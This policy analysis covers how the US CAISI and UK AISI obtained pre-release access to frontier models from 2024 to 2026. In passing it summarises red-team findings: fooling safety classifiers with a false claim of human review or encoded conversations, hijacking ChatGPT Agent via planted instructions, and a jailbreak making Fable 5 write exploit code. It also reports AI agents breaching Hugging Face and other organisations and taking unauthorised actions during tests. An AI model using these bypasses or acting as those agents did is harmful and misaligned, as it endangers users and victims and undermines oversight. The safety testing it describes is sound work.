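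Both reports say the testers had "a limited period of access" but don't give the number of days, so they don't show whether developers without a legal duty bring their models in early. The institutes wrote that more time and resources would have allowed firmer conclusions. The scores also appear to depend on the test set-up. In the o1 report, one of the comparison models solved 46 per cent of the apprentice-level tasks. AISI had tested all of those models for the Sonnet report a month earlier, and none had solved more than 36 per cent. The models had hardly changed, so most of the difference probably came from how the testers ran or scored the tasks.

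OpenAI gave the institutes an unfinished version of o1 to test. It lacked some of the protections planned for the public release and made mistakes when using tools, which the testers had to work around. Early access often involves this compromise, because an institute that sees a model sooner has more chance to influence it, but the model it tests may differ from the one the public gets.

The American institute also brought in experts from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security to help test o1. So within four months of signing, a developer that dealt with the institute was also dealing with several other parts of the federal government. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), its safety report on the model, mentioned the tests but did not include the results.

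### Security flaws found and fixed in 2025

The following year's work went deeper, and lasted longer than a brief test before release. Both companies described it on 12 September 2025.

In July, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. It found two, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI's team first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

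CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent mainly helped its team learn how the system worked. The team found flaws by attacking the product after release, and might have missed them under a law that guaranteed testing only before release.

OpenAI gave AISI its deepest access. AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May, and received versions of the models that do not refuse requests, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse. It could also read the reasoning of the models OpenAI uses to watch for misuse. Their technical staff met roughly weekly. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and by the end it needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that defeated the whole system.

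Anthropic was similarly open with both institutes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the institutes' tests of its "constitutional classifiers", programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. The testers got past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. They also found a broadly effective way to encode harmful conversations, which led Anthropic to redesign the safeguards instead of patching the one flaw. Anthropic gave the testers models at every level of protection, including none, showed them the classifiers' scores as they worked, and was in touch with them daily at critical stages.

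Anthropic also gave the testers a record of weaknesses it already knew about. This is unusually good evidence of candour, because the institutes could not have asked about those specific weaknesses, and no law required Anthropic to disclose them.

The companies chose what to publish, though, and they published successes. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mostly refer readers to the companies' posts, and neither gives an example of a request that a developer refused.

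The work also suited the developers unusually well. A company wants to know about a flaw in its safeguards whoever finds it, and can often fix it without delaying a product. In the terms of the economists' models, the help was valuable and disclosure did the developers little harm. The argument that approval powers would silence developers is about worse news, such as evidence that an unreleased model is too dangerous to sell. The 2025 work provides little evidence of how freely OpenAI or Anthropic would have shared such news.

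### A new government and new terms

The new Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, before it attacked ChatGPT Agent in testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The institute continued to test models, and OpenAI and Anthropic continued to supply them, although many people had expected it to turn from safety to promoting the industry.

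On 5 May 2026, NIST announced that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that a spokesperson described the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships as "ongoing" under updated memoranda. The government did not say which terms had changed, and it later removed the Commerce Department's web page about the new agreements without giving a reason, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

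The new terms emphasised national security. They allowed testing in classified settings, and NIST said one of their purposes was to gain a clear understanding of international AI competition. CAISI also became the industry's main contact in government for testing, much as OpenAI had asked in March 2025, but companies received no exemption from state laws.

NIST's announcement also includes CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations and its statement that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. NIST did not separate tests made before release from later ones, and gave no results. It also did not specify which developers supply such models, or which models they supply. Still, a model with reduced safeguards is probably more useful for measuring dangerous capabilities than another few weeks with the public version.

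As in 2024, the companies signed when something stricter seemed possible. The day before the announcement, journalists reported that the White House was considering compulsory review of models before release. The companies cannot have negotiated the agreements in a day, but they may well have expected the proposal. It is therefore hard to attribute the access that followed either set of agreements to goodwill alone.

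### Whether CAISI's lack of powers explains its access

Supporters of the voluntary system can point to a good record. Over two years, a body with no powers went from brief tests of two companies' models to agreements with five companies, two of which had let it study their safeguards from the inside.

CAISI had no enforcement powers during this period, so there is no American comparison to show what powers would have changed. Comparing CAISI with Britain's AISI may be more informative. Neither has such powers, yet OpenAI described much deeper access for AISI than for CAISI in 2025, so something else must explain the gap. Their tasks differed, since AISI was testing biological safeguards and CAISI was testing the security of a product. AISI also had far more money. CAISI's budget is about an eighth of AISI's, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa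 Blanca*, a version of an Associated Press report. If developers share more with testers who can help them more, a larger budget might help CAISI gain access as much as its lack of powers does.

If the goodwill argument is right, developers will withdraw when cooperation stops suiting them. As of May 2026, no company that signed an American agreement is known to have withdrawn. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement even after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk in March in a dispute over autonomous weapons. Anthropic may have valued CAISI's help, or it may not have wanted to offend another part of the government while it was fighting with the Pentagon.

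The instability came from the government. No statute establishes CAISI, and none of the bills that members of Congress had drafted to give it a permanent legal basis had passed by May 2026. In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as its director. The department replaced him before he had finished the formalities of joining, and an official said only that it had decided to go in another direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Axios reported that he held the job for four days. White House officials had worried about his links to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job.

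His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then ran CAISI as well. Frequent changes of leadership are a particular problem for candour, because an engineer who mentions an unproven worry relies on the listener to handle it sensibly, and a memorandum cannot guarantee who the listener will be next year.

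CAISI also lost much of its freedom to publish. In June 2026, officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on a Wall Street Journal report citing unnamed sources. Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish again, in which the senator called CAISI a "trusted resource" for American developers and praised its public work on Chinese models. CAISI could test many of those models without permission because the public could download them.

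A pause like this could make developers more willing to talk, since they would have less reason to fear an embarrassing report, but it also removes the public's best way to check whether they are doing so.

Congress could address most of these weaknesses without giving CAISI enforcement powers. A statute could set its budget, protect its director from dismissal without cause, and regulate what it publishes and which agencies see its data. Developers could still refuse a test, so the argument that enforcement powers would silence them does not apply to such a law. The law would only partly satisfy those who think developers' goodwill is too weak a basis for testing.

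By November 2026, the government had instead moved CAISI closer to the president. It had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Some critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought the centre might gain influence and money. A developer also has to consider whether the White House will use what the company tells the testers when deciding how to treat it.

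## Compulsion by the United States government in 2026 and what happened to access

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked officials to design a voluntary system for developers to show new models to the government. Ten days later the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, barred foreigners from using two models that Anthropic had released that week. Anthropic had let government testers attack the safeguards on those models before the launch. If government power makes developers more guarded, Anthropic had more reason than any other developer to give CAISI less access after the ban.

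### The executive order of 2 June

Trump had been due to sign an earlier version on 21 May. Officials wanted to examine models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit software flaws, before hackers could use them. The White House had invited technology executives to the ceremony, and some were already travelling when Trump called it off. He said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

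Elon Musk, Meta's founder Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks were among those who had lobbied Trump, according to Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, a retelling of a Washington Post report. Musk disputed this, writing that he had spoken to Trump only after the decision and did not know what the order contained, according to the Greek news site Enikos' *Τι μπλόκαρε το αναμενόμενο διάταγμα Τραμπ για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

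Sacks at first signalled that he could accept the draft, then turned against it the night before the ceremony, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. He and the executives argued that the review would be compulsory in practice, whatever the order's wording, because companies would fear the consequences of going ahead without clearance. Sacks added that a later administration might use the review as a weapon. Officials replied that the order would not bind a later administration anyway. OpenAI's Chris Lehane broadly supported the draft, while other companies wanted to cut its review period from 90 days to 14.

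The 90-day review was voluntary in the draft order that Trump declined to sign. Mint quotes a clause from that draft ruling out any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, and the signed order contains almost the same words. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the May draft and the June order nearly identical. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* says the order originally compelled developers to share their models, before officials made this voluntary, but it was probably describing an earlier draft.

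The main change was the length of the review. Under the May draft, officials could have had a model for up to 90 days before its public release. Under the signed order, they can have it for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". These periods end at different points, so the cut may be smaller than it looks. If a developer gave its partners the model a month before the public launch, it could still give officials access 60 days before the launch.

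The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the main tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process for measuring their cyber capabilities. The order does not name CAISI and gives its parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role. A participating developer will therefore deal mostly with security agencies, some of which may have their own uses for a model that can break into computers.

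Officials must apply "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure to the models they receive. Those rules could limit use of the models, but the order gives companies no right to enforce them in court. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing, but this did not stop the Commerce Department from using its existing powers over exports, because the order preserves all the powers agencies already had under other laws.

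A developer that stays out faces no penalty. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that it might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *New AI Executive Order* that critics could also blame the developer if a model it had not submitted later harmed national security. These pressures are modest, and a company might well accept them to keep control of its release dates.

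Agencies had until 1 August to design the system, according to the lawyers Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026). In early July the government was also negotiating voluntary standards with developers on benchmarks, release timetables and who could use new models at home and abroad, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said the framework for testing cyber capabilities was ready by the deadline. Participation was still voluntary, but by then every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic in June.

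### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending software. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own employees. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users' access to both models.

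This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. In the letter, the department cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, although the ban covered foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

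Lawyers doubted that these rules applied. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who sends a prompt receives only an answer, not the model's code or weights (the numbers that make up the model), so the developer has probably not released any technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face but was also unsure whether remote use counts as an export. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls.

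The letter did not explain the danger. The government had learned of a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities, despite safeguards meant to prevent this. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Sacks said that the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

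Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, mentions no such request. The company called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It later reported that every other model it tried, including several of its own weaker ones, could write the same exploit code.

For candour, who reported the flaw matters more than how serious it was. According to Anthropic, American officials and AISI had both tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but neither Anthropic nor Sacks traced the ban to those tests. The information came from a business partner after the release. As far as anyone has shown, the government did not punish Anthropic for something it had told CAISI. If the ban had followed from a weakness that Anthropic's engineers had pointed out to CAISI, every other developer would have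 had a clear reason to tell CAISI less. Instead, developers learned that officials might act on a report from anyone, which if anything is a reason to let CAISI find the flaws first.

The government had already punished Anthropic once that year, with the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* recounts that the company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein called the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in June. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right. If Anthropic concluded that the government was pursuing a grudge, it would have had less reason to hide test results, because hiding them would not have protected it.

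On 26 June the department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it.

By then the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI held back the wider release but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". Sacks had predicted something close to this in May, when he warned that developers would treat voluntary review as compulsory. OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse while a competitor's best models were switched off.

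### What Anthropic gave CAISI during and after the ban

Anthropic continued to work with CAISI during the ban. To restore access to Fable 5, it trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Because CAISI's public reports are on hold, this account comes mainly from Anthropic.

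For those 19 days Anthropic was roughly in the position of a developer that needs binding approval. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Anthropic behaved much as drug companies do, cooperating closely with the officials whose consent it needed. But it was showing them a repair it expected to pass, rather than a result that might lead them to block the model.

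The ban forced Anthropic to fix the flaw, which an institute without powers cannot do. According to Sacks, Anthropic had refused when officials asked. Under the ban, it produced a fix in less than three weeks, although it still considered the flaw harmless. It is less clear whether the government was right to insist, because the new classifier also blocked more innocent coding requests.

Anthropic made promises in return. Lutnick wrote that it had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future model releases and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), which cited Reuters. Anthropic published its own, more detailed list on the day the controls ended. The table sorts that list by the four possible meanings of "access".

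| Part of access | What Anthropic promised on 30 June |
|---|---|
| Early access | Expanded testing before broad release, for models that advance national-security capabilities |
| Depth | The safeguards as well as the model, technical staff to work beside the testers, and computing power for tests |
| Candour | Prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and misuse, and threat reports before publication |
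| Freedom to publish | Nothing |

Most of this extends what Anthropic was already doing for CAISI in 2025. The promise to report jailbreaks is the most interesting because it covers bad news that officials might not know to ask for. But Anthropic would decide which jailbreaks were "significant", and it had just disagreed with the government about that. It also made the promises to "designated government partners", so it could keep them by giving the NSA access to its models and CAISI less access.

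It is not clear whether CAISI tested Anthropic's later models, such as Mythos 5.1 in September. CAISI cannot currently publish, so its silence is not evidence either way. The White House's reported request to put American agencies ahead of British testers suggests that some of those agencies were still receiving models. AISI, which had no part in the June ban and no power over Anthropic, had already missed the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong (2026), *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. If enforcement powers drove developers away, one would expect the Americans to have lost access first, though Britain's loss may have had other causes.

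So CAISI kept its access despite the coercion, at least until the end of June. This is good evidence against a broad version of the silencing argument, in which developers withdraw whenever the government threatens them. It is much weaker evidence about an institute that itself holds the power to coerce, because CAISI is not known to have asked for the ban, and Lutnick, not CAISI, decided when to lift it. Anthropic's engineers could reasonably have seen CAISI's testers as the people most likely to help their case.

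Anthropic may also have cooperated because it was afraid to refuse. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a "fragile truce". A company in that position would probably hand over a model whether or not it trusted the testers, but fear is less likely to make it candid with them.

Anthropic objected to how the government had acted more than to the power itself. In its statement on 12 June, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power in an essay days before the letter arrived. A developer might favour a statute partly because it would bind competitors too, but a defined process would also let it estimate the consequences of a disclosure. In June, a company could not have guessed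 that a minor jailbreak, if that is what it was, would lead to 19 days of lost sales.

### Disclosing incidents while under investigation

Incidents that summer tested developers' candour about bad news more directly. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack on it. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, during a test of their hacking abilities. It published a full account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), in August. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

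AISI also disclosed unauthorised actions by Claude models, according to TechSpot. Anthropic paused cyber evaluations by outside testers until it had added more containment and monitoring, so access fell that August for a reason unrelated to enforcement. In its safety report on Fable 5.1, Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents as the reason.

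In early September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

The FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so the FTC did not open it to punish that disclosure. Hawley's inquiry did come after OpenAI's account, and other developers may have noticed. Still, Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI might have faced an inquiry even if it had said nothing.

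Both companies kept disclosing incidents. Anthropic reported a fourth around the time Hawley opened his inquiry, according to Reuters. Later in September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites, and it paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported. A public investigation did not stop OpenAI, at least, from reporting embarrassing events.

These events had victims, however, who could go to the press or the police, so the chance of discovery was high. In the economists' models, that makes disclosure the sensible choice even for a company that expects trouble. Concealment would have been riskier still if the FTC had already contacted the companies. By the same reasoning, a developer has less reason to disclose a failure that only its own staff can see, such as a safeguard that collapsed in an internal test. The companies were also addressing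 the public after the fact, and their statements do not show how much they had told CAISI beforehand.

On 29 September, the day before the official confirmed the FTC's investigation, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. At least two of the signatories were under federal investigation, and the government had taken one company's best models offline in June, so the signatures are poor evidence of what the companies would have agreed to freely.

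The auditor could affect candour more than the rest of the accord. An auditor inside a company may find documents that CAISI would never know to request. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and employees will probably be less frank with an auditor if they expect its findings to reach that person.

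## Britain's voluntary access arrangements, November 2023 to August 2026

Britain is a better test than the United States of whether developers cooperate out of goodwill, because AISI has never had legal power over them and most are based abroad, where the British government has little leverage. But for part of the period the government was promising a law, so developers may have cooperated in the hope of avoiding it.

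### What developers undertook at Bletchley

The access arrangement began before the institute was set up. In May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Each agreed to let British officials test new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

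The two sides had negotiated that wording but not the technical details. Officials then asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused, partly because other governments would want the same. The officials dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake. They thought keeping the companies friendly was more important.

The government did win some concessions on secrecy. The companies agreed not to keep logs of its tests on their servers or make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models. Premise B2 of the goodwill argument, that an institute without powers takes whatever is on offer, fits the dispute over weights better than the one over logs.

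On 2 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, ten companies and a group of governments endorsed a statement on testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they recognised the importance of collaborating "on testing the next generation" of AI models. The statement says that tests should take place before and after deployment, but it includes no dates and no promise by any company to give AISI a model. Governments are also expected to oversee the testing of models developed in their own countries, which for most of these companies meant the United States.

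Ministers described the agreement in stronger terms than the summit's text. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said the same day that governments and companies would work together on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records that, a week later, ministers told both Houses that companies had committed "to allow for pre-deployment testing of their frontier AI models". A developer that released a model without showing it to AISI would have broken the promise ministers described, but would not clearly have broken the one in the summit's text.

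Some companies may have promised more in private. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that, before the summit began, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed to pre-release access.

### Why the institute was not a regulator

In AISI's founding paper, also published that November, the UK government wrote that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". The reason it gave was that AISI would work with existing organisations "to avoid duplication", and would inform and complement the regulatory approach the government had already set out.

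That reason concerns how government divides its work, and nothing in the paper suggests that developers would tell a regulator less. The closest passage says that sharing information "requires a trusted actor with deep connections across all parts of the AI ecosystem". The paper adds that developers lacked clear channels for sharing information with government, and that competition law and worries about intellectual property could limit sharing between companies. The argument that developers would tell a regulator less therefore looks more like a later defence of AISI's status than the original reason for it.

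The government also acknowledged in the paper that AISI's access was not yet settled. Companies had pledged to give access to AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the government would "seek" the same for AISI.

### The models AISI received

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024, according to a progress report listed by the institute. That spring, the AI Safety Newsletter relayed a press report that only Google DeepMind, and not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, had given AISI access before a release. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model, without allowing time for British testing. Its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

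TIME later supported the favourable half of this account. Three people told the magazine that AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before launch, and two of them said the tests found no significant new risks. The unfavourable half is harder to check, because AISI and the developers do not routinely publish when AISI gets access to a model. It is also unclear whether Meta broke a promise, since it had endorsed the vague statement at Bletchley but was not among the four companies that the Ada Lovelace Institute lists as promising access.

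By November 2024 the AI Safety Institute (AISI) had evaluated 16 models. TIME could identify only three frontier models that AISI had tested before launch, though it may have tested others: Gemini Ultra, and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 models, which it tested jointly with the American institute. By October 2025 the total had passed 30, according to a minister's answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). So AISI tested models at about the same rate in its second year as in its first. The total includes both released and unreleased models, and doesn't show how much access AISI had to them.

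AISI's access deepened over this period. In January 2025 its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that, at least with the access AISI then had, some experiments were possible only inside the companies. Later that year OpenAI and Anthropic gave it the prototypes, unguarded models and internal material described earlier. Anthropic also gave testers access at various stages of a model's development. In November 2025 AISI published tests of whether a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 behaved as intended. By July 2026 AISI was running test attacks on the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally.

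Developers also acted on AISI's findings. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI's tests had found "a large number of AI model vulnerabilities" that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed before release, according to Parallel Parliament. This only somewhat weakens the part of B2 about repairs, because Narayan did not say how many vulnerabilities the companies had left unfixed.

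Some of the later agreements had little to do with testing. In February 2025 the UK government announced a deal with Anthropic in the same press release as AISI's change of name (*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). A separate unit was responsible for the deal, which concerned public services, scientific research and economic growth. AISI's own agreements included a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

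The Anthropic deal still matters for AISI's independence. A government that wants a company's investment has a reason not to offend it, and AISI is part of the department that was courting Anthropic. A law compelling access would not remove that reason.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had reportedly been the most cooperative developer in 2024. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, free for anyone to use, without publishing a safety report. A Google executive explained the missing report by calling the release "experimental". Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google would not say whether AISI had tested the model, although it had given AISI earlier Gemini models.

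Google published a short account of Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after the model's March release, and a fuller one on 28 April. The second mentioned outside testers but did not name them. In August a spokesperson told TIME that Gemini models undergo safety checks "including by UK AISI" as part of their development. Google then confirmed that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it.

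Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The signatories relied mainly on promises that companies had made at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, to report publicly on their models' risks and explain whether governments had taken part in testing. Google said it was honouring those promises.

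The signatories had a good case on transparency, because Google took five months to say when AISI had received the model. Their case on access was weaker under the Seoul text. It says that when information is too sensitive to publish, companies should share it with their home government, which for Google is the United States, as Fortune noted. Google could have met that promise without showing AISI anything before a launch.

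If an experimental release does not count as deployment, Google could have given AISI the model in April, while the public was already using it, and still called the test "pre-deployment". Any law on early access would need to define release so that companies could not postpone it by labelling a model "experimental". Officials would also need to publish the dates of access, because outsiders could not tell in this case that access had come late until Google said so.

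Google's cooperation seems to have recovered without a law. In a January 2026 question, a member of Parliament treated it as established that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to the next major model, Gemini 3. Public embarrassment may have helped, but Google's interest in AISI's tests may have helped too.

### What ministers claim and what others record

On 20 May 2026 Narayan told the Commons that AISI was one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with "all the frontier companies" before they deployed models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). He was more precise on 8 July, when he told the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) inquiry that Britain was the only country outside the United States with pre-deployment access to closed models from Google DeepMind,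 Anthropic and OpenAI. He did not include Meta or xAI. He said AISI had evaluated all three companies' recent "core frontier models", but he did not know whether that was true of the first generation.

Charlie Maynard, a member of the committee, told Narayan that AISI had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. He said it had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing time was so short. Narayan replied that AISI had evaluated the models, that the developers' "safety cards" included its work, and that he could send the committee further details.

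Both accounts can be true, because a minister can truthfully say that a developer gave AISI a model before launch even if the testers had too little time to finish or the developer then changed the safeguards. Developers' own documents have not always been much more detailed than that, as OpenAI's system card for o1 and Google's accounts of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed.

Ministers have also been selective about which models they discuss. In January 2026 Narayan declined to say whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release, citing "commercial and security sensitivities", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He gave the same answer about xAI's Grok in March, according to Parallel Parliament. But in June a minister told the Lords that AISI had been able to examine both Mythos and Fable before release, according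 to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If ministers confirm access only when it reflects well on them, their statements will make access look more complete than it is.

| Model | AISI's access | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Before release | Unnamed people, to TIME |
| Claude 3 | None before release | Press report relayed by the AI Safety Newsletter |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet; o1 | Before release | The developers and AISI |
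| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Only after release | Google |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before release | AISI |
| Gemini 3 | Before release | A parliamentary question, which the minister did not dispute |
| GPT-5.5 | Final configuration not verified | Maynard |
| Fable 5 | Before release, but for a short time | Anthropic and a minister; Maynard on the short time |

Narayan based his case for the voluntary system on this access. He told the committee that Britain had obtained it through "state capacity", meaning skilled staff whom developers find useful. He knew of no country, "certainly outside the United States", that had obtained it by statute, so he asked why Britain should change a method that worked.

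His evidence supports the claim that a capable institute can get early access without enforcement powers. It provides little basis for predicting what would happen if the same institute gained them, because he had no example of a body with both powers and early access. He called Britain's access "very tenuous" and worried that the companies are not British, which limits what Britain can demand. He did not tell the committee that developers would become less candid if the institute gained powers.

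### The law that did not arrive

Sunak's Conservative government had favoured light regulation. Before the July 2024 general election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after Labour won, had said during the campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests.

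In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute wrote that the government planned to put it on a "statutory footing". That can mean as little as a legal basis for its existence, but the institute called the change a critical step towards "the power and independence required to enhance the safety of AI". It also thought a statute would make clear to developers how to work with it.

*UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that officials wanted to test more companies' models and that the promised legislation would make this easier. The institute had an obvious interest in gaining authority, but the people who dealt with developers every week seem to have expected a law to widen their access, the opposite of the silencing argument's prediction.

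By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans in order to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach. In July an MP asked whether ministers would give AISI statutory powers. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention AISI. In October a member of the Lords asked about "binding regulatory functions". Baroness Lloyd of Effra praised AISI's research and repeated the point about existing regulators, according to Parallel Parliament. Neither minister ruled out giving AISI statutory powers.

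Narayan went slightly further in July 2026, when he told the committee that a statute "at some point might be a helpful improvement". eWeek reported in August that Britain had still not announced compulsory testing.

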